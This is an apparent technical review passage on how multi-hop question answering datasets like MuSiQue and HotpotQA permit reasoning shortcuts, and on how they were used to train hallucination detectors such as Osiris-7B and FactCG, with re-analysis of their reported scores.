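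XLNet, a strong language model at the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points went beyond disconnected reasoning. A much simpler model had roughly the same number of such points, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning. The test is a little unfair to models that remember facts. A model that learned the date 1947 in training could use it to pick the right country, and the test would still count this as disconnected reasoning.

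The same paper proposes a remedy that resembles training a hallucination detector. Each question appears in three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that are each missing one. The complete version omits an irrelevant paragraph so that the model can't identify it by length. The model must classify whether the evidence is sufficient, and it gets credit for its answer only if it classifies all three versions correctly.

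Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to exploit disconnected reasoning, to measure how well a model could still score using shortcuts. Its F1 was 59.8 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones. On a stricter metric that also counts the supporting sentences, it scored 47 with Jiang and Bansal's misleading paragraphs, 36 with the missing-evidence versions and 33 with both. Removing evidence blocked more shortcuts than adding misleading text, and combining them blocked the most.

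### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The same group designed MuSiQue to prevent models from answering questions by jumping to the last step. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, so it completes all *k* steps with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 80%, reasoning through every step works 64% of the time on two-hop questions but only 41% of the time on four-hop questions. Now suppose that skipping to the last step works half the time, however long the chain is. This shortcut is worse than full reasoning on two-hop questions but better on four-hop ones, so longer chains need more protection against shortcuts.

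Trivedi and colleagues built the dataset in eight steps:

1. They collected single-hop questions from five datasets and dropped those that five trained models all got completely wrong, since these probably contained errors.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name mentioned in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) fits with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba).
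3. They hid the linking name, leaving "Who succeeded ___?", and gave trained models the right paragraph along with nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the pair was no good. They also dropped pairs whose first question the models could answer without any text. Only 26.5% of the second questions and 74.5% of the first questions passed.
4. They joined the remaining pairs into structures with two to four hops. Some are straight chains, and others have branches that meet at a later step.
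5. They divided the data so that the training questions share no component question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test questions.
6. They filled each context up to 20 paragraphs. The distractors are themselves supporting paragraphs for other single-hop questions in the collection, so they don't stand out. The search for them used the component questions with the intermediate answers removed.
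7. Crowdworkers checked that each link referred to the same thing in both questions, then wrote a single question such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
8. For the contrast question, they picked one step at random and rebuilt the context without any paragraph that contains that step's answer.

To see whether this worked, they compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which has about 190,000 questions. *ConRAG* (2026) explains that some questions in 2WikiMultihopQA come from logical rules, such as the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the dataset, concluded that it ensures multi-hop reasoning. The results below suggest that it does not. Except in the last row, they are F1 scores for models trained on about 20,000 questions from each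 dataset.

| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| The paragraphs without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Human readers with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

A model given only a single paragraph scores about half as high on MuSiQue as on the other two datasets. The oddest result is on 2WikiMultihopQA, where a model can often guess the answer without seeing the question, scoring 50.1.

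Without the filter in step 3, the single-paragraph model's F1 rises from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split instead of step 5, it rises to 85.1, and a model that never sees the question reaches 69.5. The random split puts the same component questions in both training and testing, so a model can remember them. A detector built from composed questions and tested on a random portion of them could get a similarly inflated score.

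The contrast questions make shortcuts even less useful. Scoring is stricter, because a model gets credit for an answer only if it also recognises which version of the question is answerable. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best ordinary model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

Models can probably still use shortcuts to skip steps on some questions. A model that works through the steps one at a time had an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions, roughly as expected if errors accumulate. A model that answers directly stayed at about 42 regardless of the number of hops. This could happen if it skipped steps, although the longer questions could also be easier in other ways.

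### False trails and memorised answers

The models in these early studies had trained on the datasets, so they could have learned the datasets' quirks. Current language models have much more general training, and the methods that misled earlier models don't always mislead them. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave Jiang and Bansal's misleading paragraphs to three open models, and none did worse.

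GPT-4 was then used to write more convincing fake paragraphs. One HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is Spy Hunter and the answer is Adam Dawes. The fake paragraphs describe a different 1983 combat game, made by Atari, and its 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. They form a complete path to a wrong answer that only the developer's name rules out, and GPT-4 gave that answer.

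GPT-3.5's F1 dropped from 78.5 to 43.1 with two such false paths in the context, the 45% relative fall mentioned earlier. GPT-4 lost 14 points. Bhuiya and colleagues also tested a smaller model trained on HotpotQA, which lost 23.7 points when every fake paragraph imitated the one containing the answer and 19.9 when the fake paragraphs covered both hops. Llama-2-70B, an open language model, lost more when they covered both hops (14.5 points against 10.1). Paragraphs that imitate the answer's paragraph share more words with the question, so the researchers take the difference as a sign that the smaller model relied more on matching words. Detectors usually go through the same kind of training as the smaller model, so they may also learn to rely on matching words, even if they start from a good language model.

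*REALHOP*, a 2026 test of newer models, took questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max had answered correctly, removed the evidence for one hop at a time, and counted how often the models then failed. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Correct with all the evidence | Correct with one hop's evidence removed | Removals that stopped a correct answer |
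|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA with Bhuiya and colleagues' false paths | 87.8% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text made almost no difference. Even on MuSiQue, then, the models usually did without the missing hop.

One explanation is that models remember the answers. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, asked models the questions with no context at all. GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions, 35% of those from 2WikiMultihopQA and 27% of those from MuSiQue. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 26%, 24% and 9%. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, because HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA include comparisons with only two possible answers. But guessing can't explain why Claude 3 Haiku still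 gave the original answer 40% of the time when Fang and colleagues reworded HotpotQA questions to contradict the originals.

To make the hops matter, *REALHOP* also rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and gave every step a rival path that leads to a wrong answer. The share of removals that prevented a correct answer rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions when they had all the evidence. In a smaller set of 73 questions, new names and rewritten evidence raised the share from 23% to 58%, and rival paths raised it further to 91%. Memory and the lack of good alternatives in the original contexts therefore both seem to be large parts of the problem.

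### Errors in the labels

Some labels are wrong, which is a separate problem from shortcuts that give the right label for the wrong reason. One of MuSiQue's creators checked 50 questions from the version with contrast questions and agreed with the "answerable" or "unanswerable" label for 45 of them. The sample is small, so the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. In *REALHOP*, reviewers excluded 7 of 80 MuSiQue questions because the question or its answer was ambiguous, incomplete or invalid.

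Some questions also have several good answers. *A²Search* (2025) estimates that this is true of 19.7% of questions in MuSiQue, 11.1% in HotpotQA and 8.6% in 2WikiMultihopQA, based on automatic judgements of answers from five models. Single-hop datasets have the same problem, with estimates of 7.0% for TriviaQA and 14.7% for PopQA. If someone creates a negative example by changing the answer, the new answer could also be valid, and the example would then teach a detector to reject a supported statement. This risk seems greatest in MuSiQue, even though it is the best of the three multi-hop datasets at blocking shortcuts.

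### What this means for training a detector

A shortcut for answering a question may not work for checking the answer. In the bonobo example, a model can answer from the bonobo paragraph alone, but only the reserve paragraph supports the full statement's claim that the reserve was established to protect this animal. If we delete the reserve paragraph and label the statement "unsupported", a detector that uses the shortcut will get the example wrong. The weak distractors then make the example more useful, because they lead the detector into a mistake that training can correct.

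If we change the answer instead, the shortcut works again, because the bonobo paragraph alone is enough to reject a wrong name. A detector that has memorised the correct answer can also reject a changed one without reading anything, but memory misleads it when the answer is true and the evidence is missing. The choice of negative examples may therefore matter as much as the choice of dataset.

If we create missing evidence by removing only the supporting paragraph, as in the 2020 remedy, another paragraph may contain the same fact, making the label "unsupported" wrong. MuSiQue avoids this by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to the chosen step. But this can also remove the final answer, as in the Keleş example, and a detector can then predict the label just by checking whether the answer appears.

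The problem should be worst for two-hop questions, which make up about two thirds of MuSiQue. In a longer chain, removing an early step can leave the last paragraph in place, and the detector has to notice that the earlier step is missing. Rebuilding the questions with rival paths, as in *REALHOP*, would help with the short ones too, if some negative examples propose the rival path's answer. That answer appears in the context with its own supporting text, so the detector has to check which path fits the question. 2WikiMultihopQA looks like the riskiest choice of the three because a model can often guess its answers from the paragraphs alone.

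Even a flawed multi-hop dataset might require more checking than SQuAD, which has no second hop. The evidence supports this, but the advantage may be small. Suppose we make negatives from HotpotQA's bridge questions by changing the answers, and a detector that reads only one paragraph misses only the negatives from the 27% of questions that need both hops. By the formula in the previous section, it scores 86.5%, so learning to check both hops adds at most 13.5 points. The maximum gain is 25 points if every negative breaks a random hop, and zero on SQuAD.

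There is also evidence that simple, artificial questions can teach models to combine facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on template-generated questions about invented people, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Because the facts were invented, the models could not answer from memory. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the F1 of a 0.6-billion-parameter model by 56% to 131% on real multi-hop datasets, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

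Two details weaken this evidence for training detectors on multi-hop questions. When Kabra and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to imitate worked solutions, performance improved on the artificial questions but not on the real ones. Detectors usually learn from labelled examples in a similar way. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems and logic puzzles, which have no passages to combine, also improved the models' answers to real multi-hop questions, so at least some of the benefit came from practice at reasoning in several steps.

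## The detector trained on altered MuSiQue questions

In May 2025, Shan and colleagues turned MuSiQue into a set of correct and false answers, fine-tuned four language models on it and tested them on RAGTruth. The largest model, Osiris-7B, caught 93.8% of the hallucinations, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o, but it also flagged most of the responses without any. The researchers didn't train a detector on single-hop questions, so their results don't show whether training on multi-hop questions caused the high recall.

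### The training data

The training set has 39,876 examples, 49.5% of them hallucinations. Shan and colleagues built it with a method adapted from Lynx, an earlier detector. For a supported example, they gave GPT-4o a MuSiQue question with its evidence and correct answer, and asked it to explain why the answer is right. For a hallucination, they gave it the same material and asked for a subtly different false answer and a short description of what it had changed. The evidence averages 2,199 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the explanations average 45.5.

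In the first step, which the researchers call verification, the prompt tells GPT-4o that the answer is correct and asks it to justify that answer, so this step probably caught few errors in MuSiQue. The researchers mention no check on the false answers, so some may be valid alternative answers that were mislabeled.

It is also unclear whether the training data include questions with missing evidence. The 39,876 examples could be MuSiQue's 19,938 answerable training questions, each used once with a correct answer and once with a false one. They could also come from MuSiQue-Full, the version with contrast questions, which has exactly 39,876 training questions. Shan and colleagues count the contrast questions among MuSiQue's advantages, but the only hallucinations they describe are changed answers. If they left the contrast questions out, Osiris was never trained on a correct answer with a gap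 in its evidence, the kind of example that most directly penalises a detector for skipping a hop.

They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Which hops a false answer breaks

One example is the question "Who did the band of the song Creeping Death collaborate with?" The evidence shows that the song is by Metallica and that Metallica collaborated with the San Francisco Symphony. GPT-4o changed the answer to the Berlin Philharmonic.

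The first hop is still true, since "Creeping Death" is a Metallica song. Only the second hop is false, because Metallica partnered with a different orchestra. This looks like the weakness described earlier, where every false answer breaks the last hop and a detector can ignore the earlier hops.

This false answer is more plausible than that, though. According to the evidence, the Berlin Philharmonic worked with another band, the Scorpions. If "Creeping Death" were a Scorpions song, the answer would be right. A detector that only checks whether the orchestra worked with a band will accept the answer. To reject it, the detector has to identify whose song "Creeping Death" is.

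If GPT-4o had written "London Symphony Orchestra" instead, a detector could have rejected the answer just by checking whether the name appears in the evidence. The prompt allowed false answers that appear in the evidence and ones that don't, and Shan and colleagues don't report how many there are of each. Qwen2.5 may also have rejected the Berlin Philharmonic from memory, since Metallica is so famous.

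The explanations can contain small hallucinations of their own. In one, GPT-4o wrote that the Berlin Philharmonic is not the orchestra Metallica worked with for "Creeping Death". Metallica is the right band, but nothing in the quoted evidence connects the collaboration to this song.

The example of a correct answer is judged by a rather lenient standard. It names Álvaro de Mendaña as the discoverer of Tuvalu, the country where the island of Tepuka lies. The printed extract describes him as the first European to sail through an archipelago and mentions that he sighted the island of Nui, but the reader has to know that Nui belongs to Tuvalu. RAGTruth's annotators were stricter, since one of their four categories of hallucination covers details that a model inferred without explicit support.

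### Results on RAGTruth

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4% | 40.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned (Osiris-7B) | 93.8% | 36.6% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.8% | 23.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 85.7% | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5% | 23.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 17.0% | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.8% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
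| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 17.9% | 27.0% | 21.5% |

Osiris-7B's recall is 22.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, but its precision and F1 are lower. (The paper also gives the recall lead as 23.8%, which seems to be a slip.) Fine-tuning raised precision by an average of 4.55 points across the four model sizes, but lowered it by 3.6 points in the largest, the 7-billion-parameter model.

### How many responses Osiris flags

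A recall of 93.8% means little without the test set's base rate of hallucinations, which is at most about 40%, as explained earlier. Other scores from Niu and colleagues give a closer estimate. When they prompted GPT-4-turbo to find hallucinations, it caught every one in the 900 data-to-text responses with a precision of 64.3%, so at most 64.3% of those responses, or 579, can be hallucinations. A detector's overall recall is the average of its recalls on the three tasks, weighted by the number of hallucinations in each. Comparing two detectors' recalls therefore shows that data-to-text accounts for about 62% of all the hallucinations, which puts the total at roughly 940 out of 2,700 responses, or 35%.

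Later results are consistent with this. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen detectors on the same responses. Their recalls fit totals of 160 responses with hallucinations in question answering, 204 in summaries and 579 in data-to-text. For instance, all sixteen recalls on question answering are whole numbers of 160ths, allowing for rounding. The three totals add up to 943, or 34.9% of the test set. The rate is noticeably higher in the training portion, which has 15,090 responses according to *LUMINA* (2025), another paper on detection. About 44.5% of those contain hallucinations.

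With 943 hallucinations and 1,757 supported responses, the published scores translate into approximate counts.

| Detector | Responses flagged | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 2,700 | 943 | 1,757 | 50% |
| Osiris-7B | 2,418 | 885 | 1,533 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,557 | 626 | 931 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 1,502 | 670 | 832 | 62% |

Osiris-7B flags 2,418 responses, about 90% of the total, including 87% of the supported ones. Flagging the same number at random would catch about 845 hallucinations, only 40 fewer than Osiris. A detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 52%, less than a point below Osiris. Shan and colleagues call its accuracy competitive in their abstract but give no figure. Based on the counts, its accuracy is 41%, compared with 54% before fine-tuning and 59% for GPT-4o.

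The 3-billion-parameter model's recall rose from 5.8% to 85.7%, but it flags about 85% of responses, so it does no better than chance. Even after fine-tuning, the two smallest models' precision stayed below the base rate, so a response they flag is less likely than average to be a hallucination.

Fine-tuning improved Osiris-7B's balanced accuracy only if fewer than about 30% of the responses were hallucinations. If more than about 38% were, the published scores would be impossible, because they would imply more false alarms than there were supported responses.

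All this assumes that Shan and colleagues scored whole responses, counting one as flagged if the detector listed at least one unsupported span, but the paper doesn't say so. If they instead measured how much the listed spans overlap with those the annotators marked, the base-rate calculation would not apply. But scores for spans are usually much lower. Niu and colleagues measured a precision of 18.4% on spans for the prompted GPT-4-turbo, against 46.9% on whole responses. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B's 40.2% and GPT-4o's 44.6% look like scores for whole responses. Osiris-7B's scores are also almost identical to those given earlier for the GPT-3.5 prompt on whole responses.

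### The case for high recall

Shan and colleagues accept low precision in exchange for high recall. In medicine, finance or law, a missed hallucination can do serious harm. If a detector catches nearly all hallucinations, people need to review only the responses it flags. Osiris-7B is also cheap to run. On a single graphics card it produces about 142 tokens per second, compared with 97 for GPT-4o.

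The time saved depends on how many responses the detector clears. Osiris-7B clears about 282 of the 2,700, so reviewers would still read nine out of ten. About a fifth of the responses it clears (58) are hallucinations. If hallucinations were rarer and the detector's error rates stayed the same, reviewers would save little more time. At a hallucination rate of 10%, it would flag 88% of responses, and only 11% of those would be hallucinations.

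Osiris-7B flags 2,418 responses, and a reviewer who reads them all would find 885 hallucinations. With GPT-4o, a reviewer could read the 1,502 responses it flags and another 916 chosen at random from the rest, and could expect to find about 879. The same procedure with Qwen2.5-7B before fine-tuning would find about 865, so fine-tuning adds about 20 hallucinations for the same amount of reading. The paper doesn't report an AUROC, which would show whether there is a better threshold.

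Osiris-7B's lead over GPT-4o may also be due to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same responses with their own prompt. Across the three tasks, it caught 883 of the 943 hallucinations, almost exactly as many as Osiris-7B, but flagged only about 1,534 responses, for a precision of 58%. When they asked GPT-4o to reason first, it caught fewer hallucinations but raised far fewer false alarms.

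They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind Osiris-7B, on RAGTruth's own training data. It flagged only 920 responses, about 785 of which contained hallucinations, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. This test is much easier because the same six language models wrote the training and test responses, and the same team labelled them. But the result shows that the model is large enough for the task, so the problem with Osiris-7B must come mostly from its training data or how the researchers used it.

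### Short answers and long responses

A MuSiQue answer is usually a name or a date, whereas RAGTruth responses average 131 words, and one unsupported detail makes the whole response a hallucination. A detector that wrongly rejects even a modest share of statements will therefore flag most long responses. Suppose a supported response makes ten statements and the detector wrongly rejects 19% of statements, independently of one another. It will flag 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%, of such responses, about the same share as Osiris-7B flags. Osiris-7B could therefore be much better at judging single statements than its RAGTruth scores suggest.

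The errors also differ. In the training data, a wrong name replaces the right one, whereas models in RAGTruth more often add something that the source doesn't mention, especially when they answer questions. Two thirds of the test responses are news summaries and restaurant descriptions rather than answers to questions. GPT-4o had labelled each training answer as hallucinated or not, but the test required a list of unsupported spans. The smaller models often got this format wrong, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini to repair it.

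Training a detector on false answers written on request may not prepare it well for the mistakes models make on their own. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on several datasets. F1 reached 99.6% on HaluEval, where ChatGPT was asked to write the false answers, but only 66% to 69% on two datasets of mistakes that models had made unprompted, including the question answering part of RAGTruth. In a plot of the texts, HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while the natural hallucinations were mixed in with the supported responses. A detector can apparently learn to recognise false answers written on request by something other than their lack of support.

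Osiris may have learned to recognise who wrote an answer. GPT-4o wrote all the false answers in its training set and none of the correct ones, whereas language models wrote every response in RAGTruth. A detector that flagged language-model wording would therefore flag nearly all of RAGTruth. But answers like "Berlin Philharmonic" contain very little wording to recognise, so this is at most part of the explanation.

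The share of hallucinations in the training data is a less likely cause. Hallucinations made up 49.5% of Osiris's training set, not far above RAGTruth's 43.1%. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that some question answering datasets made their detector flag too much and lowered its F1 on RAGTruth, but between 89% and 100% of the examples in those datasets were hallucinations. They also found that extra data helped only when it resembled the test data, and that this resemblance mattered more than the amount of data.

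RAGTruth isn't a good test of multi-hop checking. Its everyday questions come with only three short passages, and its items average 801 tokens, according to *LettuceDetect* (2025), which describes a detector trained on RAGTruth. That is little more than a third of the average length of the evidence in Osiris's training set. Osiris-7B might have learned to follow chains of evidence across twenty paragraphs, a skill that RAGTruth rarely tests. A test on MuSiQue questions kept out of training would have helped show whether it did, but Shan and colleagues report results only for RAGTruth.

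### The missing single-hop detector

Shan and colleagues write that existing detectors fail on real retrieval-augmented output because they learn mainly from single-hop questions. Testing that would have required a second detector trained in the same way on single-hop questions, but they compared Osiris only with GPT-4o and with Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained as detectors. Training on any labelled hallucinations, including ones made from single-hop SQuAD questions, might have raised recall.

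Comparing this detector with one trained on altered SQuAD questions would show which dataset is more useful, but not why, because the datasets differ in context length, distractors and unanswerable questions as well as the number of hops. GPT-4o can also write false answers that are harder to detect for MuSiQue, because twenty paragraphs on related subjects contain many more plausible wrong names than one paragraph does.

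MuSiQue itself offers a way round this. Trivedi and colleagues built it from 21,020 single-hop questions, each with its own answer and supporting paragraph. The last question in a chain has the same answer as the whole chain. One could therefore replace each multi-hop question with its last component and leave everything else as it is. The "Creeping Death" example would look like this:

| | Multi-hop version | Single-hop version |
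|---|---|---|
| Question | Who did the band of the song Creeping Death collaborate with? | Who did Metallica collaborate with? |
| Evidence | 20 paragraphs | the same 20 paragraphs |
| Correct answer | San Francisco Symphony | San Francisco Symphony |
| False answer | Berlin Philharmonic | Berlin Philharmonic |

Both sets would have 39,876 examples with the same paragraphs and the same answers. If the detector trained on the multi-hop version did better, the likely reason would be that it had to infer the band. If the two detectors did equally well, the benefit of MuSiQue would have to come from its long contexts, its distractors or the false answers.

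Trivedi and colleagues had already used this format. They trained a model on the single-hop questions with the full twenty paragraphs, as part of a question answering system that works through MuSiQue one step at a time. For MuSiQue-Full, they also trained the model to judge whether the paragraphs contain enough information.

The swap would make the single-hop set more repetitive, because the same component can appear in up to 100 multi-hop questions. It would also change some labels when evidence is missing, though not when answers are changed. If the evidence lacks Keleş's birthplace, the multi-hop statement about Gökçek is unsupported, but the single-hop statement that Gökçek was in charge of Ankara is still supported. Removing evidence only for the last hop would keep the labels the same, but it would exclude examples in which an earlier hop fails. Those examples, where multi-hop data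 should help most, would need a separate comparison.

No one seems to have published a replication of Osiris, with or without such a control. *Hallucination Self-Play* is the closest later work. After training Qwen2.5-7B on RAGTruth, Yang and colleagues trained it further on questions from HotpotQA. A second copy of the model wrote false answers and was rewarded when they were hard, but not impossible, for the detector to catch. One round of this training raised the detector's F1, averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks, from 78.9 to 80.5.

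In another version, the detector wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its average F1 rose from 70.1 to 74.3 over three rounds. Its F1 on data-to-text rose from 72.2 to 81.4, although all the additional examples were answers to questions, so training on multi-hop questions can improve detection in quite different kinds of output. The answers differ in form from those in Osiris. Yang and colleagues had the model write full responses because HotpotQA's own answers are much shorter than what a language model normally writes.

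But they didn't try single-hop questions either, so SQuAD might have worked just as well. One of their comparisons suggests that the false answers matter a great deal. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, for two rounds on HotpotQA and tested it on LLM-AggreFact. When the writer of the false answers improved along with the detector, the average score after the second round was 84.4. When the writer stayed the same, the score was 73.6, lower than before either round. Both versions used the same multi-hop dataset and amount of training.

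## Adding multi-hop examples to a fact-checker's training data

Before building their detector, FactCG, Lei and colleagues found that language models write more complicated claims than the ones earlier detectors trained on. They counted the hops behind supported claims in RAGTruth and synthetic claims in MiniCheck's training data.

| Hops | RAGTruth, data-to-text | RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth, question answering | MiniCheck's synthetic claims |
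|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 or more | 7.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

To count hops, GPT-4o listed the facts in each document as triples (two entities and the relation between them), such as "Keleş, Ankara, was born in", and then picked out the triples that the claim relied on. A claim's hop count is the number of triples in the largest group of these triples linked by shared entities. Lei and colleagues left out unsupported claims because the document may not contain the facts behind them.

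This is a looser definition of a hop than the one used so far. "Keleş was born in Ankara in 1988" relies on two linked triples, so it counts as two hops, although one sentence of his biography is enough to check it. The table therefore shows the number of connected facts in a claim, which can be higher than the number of passages a detector has to combine. Real claims average 1.7 to 1.9 connected facts, and MiniCheck's synthetic claims average about 1.4. Lei and colleagues hypothesised that training on more complex claims would produce a better detector.

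### Turning questions and documents into claims

They took their new examples from three sources. One was HotpotQA, whose hard questions they turned into statements. They made negatives as described earlier, by having GPT-4o delete a random link from the document while changing as little of the text as possible.

Their prompt demonstrates this with the relation between India and its area. The original text describes India as the seventh-largest country by area and the second-most populous. The edited text drops only the area ranking. All the important names are still there, so a detector can't get the label right just by looking for a missing name, as it sometimes can with MuSiQue's contrast questions.

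From MuSiQue they took the three- and four-hop questions. The answerable versions became supported examples, and the contrast questions became negatives.

The third source needs no questions. GPT-4o extracted triples from about 1,300 documents used to create MiniCheck's synthetic data. A program then selected chains of three or four triples, and GPT-4o wrote a short sentence mentioning every entity in the chain. Deleting one relation from the document produced the matching negative example.

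| Source | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 6,734 | 1,479 |
| MuSiQue | 5,385 | 1,048 |
| Documents | 1,034 | 1,034 |

These 16,714 examples brought the training set to about 52,000, roughly half as many again as MiniCheck's.

The claims made from documents have to name every entity, so the detector has no link to work out. One might read "Keleş was born in Ankara, where Gökçek was mayor." A claim made from a question would be "Gökçek was in charge in the city where Keleş was born", which leaves out Ankara. By the earlier distinction, the document claims have several explicit parts, and only the question claims omit a fact needed to check them.

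Training on the question claims also rewards a detector rather little for checking everything, because 83% of them are supported. With that split, a detector that checks only one fixed hop out of two is right 91% of the time, compared with 75% when the labels are balanced. Learning to check the other hop therefore improves accuracy by at most 9 points instead of 25.

A filter may have caused the imbalance. Lei and colleagues ran an existing natural language inference model on the HotpotQA examples and removed those it classified correctly, to keep the difficult ones. If that model tended to reject supported claims about long documents, most of the remaining examples would be supported. (For MuSiQue they write that they removed the examples the model got wrong, but that may be a slip, since it would keep the easy ones.) The HotpotQA examples were therefore selected for difficulty as well as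 for being multi-hop, and single-hop examples selected in the same way might also have helped.

### Results on LLM-AggreFact

Unlike Shan and colleagues, Lei and colleagues trained the same models with and without the multi-hop examples. They used three fairly small models, RoBERTa-large, DeBERTa-v3-large and Flan-T5-large, and followed MiniCheck's training recipe. The scores below are balanced accuracies, averaged over the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

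| Model | MiniCheck, tuned thresholds | FactCG, tuned thresholds | MiniCheck, one threshold | FactCG, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

With tuned thresholds, FactCG does better than MiniCheck on all three models, and the DeBERTa version also beats GPT-4o, which scored 75.9. Lei and colleagues used labelled validation data to pick a separate threshold for each of the eleven collections, but did no such tuning for GPT-4o. With a threshold of 0.5 everywhere, the DeBERTa version falls just behind GPT-4o, and the advantage over MiniCheck disappears on the other two models. The tuned scores are still useful to developers who have labelled examples from their own application and can tune a threshold too. For someone who wants to use the detector as it comes, the second pair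 of columns is the better guide, and it shows a benefit from the new data only for DeBERTa.

Lei and colleagues then left out parts of the multi-hop data to measure how much each part contributed. The table shows how many points the average fell, using tuned thresholds.

| Left out | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from questions | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Claims from documents | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
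| Both | 1.85 | 3.08 | 1.26 |

Leaving out the 2,068 document claims lowered scores slightly more on every model than leaving out the 14,646 question claims. When the question claims are the only multi-hop data, they add 2.54 points on DeBERTa, 1.12 on RoBERTa and 0.19 on Flan-T5. The document claims alone add 2.99, 1.15 and 0.36. This weakens the case that hidden links are what makes multi-hop questions good training material, because the document claims have none. But the document claims have other advantages. Half of them are negatives, they read more like ordinary prose, and the models were trained on them in the second and last stage.

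When the document claims contained only chains of facts, the averages were 75.4, 77.2 and 76.7, slightly higher than the 74.7, 77.1 and 76.0 obtained when they also included branching structures, in which several facts connect to the same entity. Lei and colleagues suggest that a branching claim is easier to check because it breaks up into several shorter chains. The result supports using linked steps, but the differences are at most 0.7 points.

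### How much of the gain could be noise

Lei and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but their figures give some idea of how much a second run might differ. The RoBERTa model trained without multi-hop data in the ablation should match MiniCheck's RoBERTa version, since the recipe is nominally the same, but it scores about 73.5 and MiniCheck scores 74.4. That 0.9-point gap is as large as the biggest loss from leaving out the question claims. For Flan-T5, the two averages agree to within 0.1, but the scores on one collection of news summaries differ by almost 5 points.

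The test set adds more uncertainty. The average gives all eleven collections equal weight, although one has 16,371 claims and another only 358. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) calculated a 95% interval of 78.5 to 80.5 for their own detector's average on this benchmark, and they warn that a gap of a point or less may not be informative. Some uncertainty remained even when they tested two detectors on the same claims. One led by 1.7 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.5.

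By that standard, DeBERTa's 3.08-point gain from all the multi-hop data is probably more than luck in the choice of test claims. The losses of 0.70, 0.09 and 0.90 points from removing the question claims could easily be noise. Lei and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰ for DeBERTa's gain, but it comes from a t-test on 100 random resamples of the test set, and it would shrink with more resamples. It also can't account for differences between training runs.

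For DeBERTa, Lei and colleagues rephrased the input as a yes-or-no question about whether the claim follows from the paragraph, and they mention that this worked well. They don't state whether the DeBERTa model trained without multi-hop data received the same wording. If it didn't, some of DeBERTa's 3-point gain may come from the wording.

FactCG's score is still respectable for its size. Its DeBERTa version has about 0.4 billion parameters. By November 2026 the best averages on the benchmark were around 79.5, and Hobbs and Hinson list 27-billion-parameter models in the next few places.

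### Evidence in separate chunks

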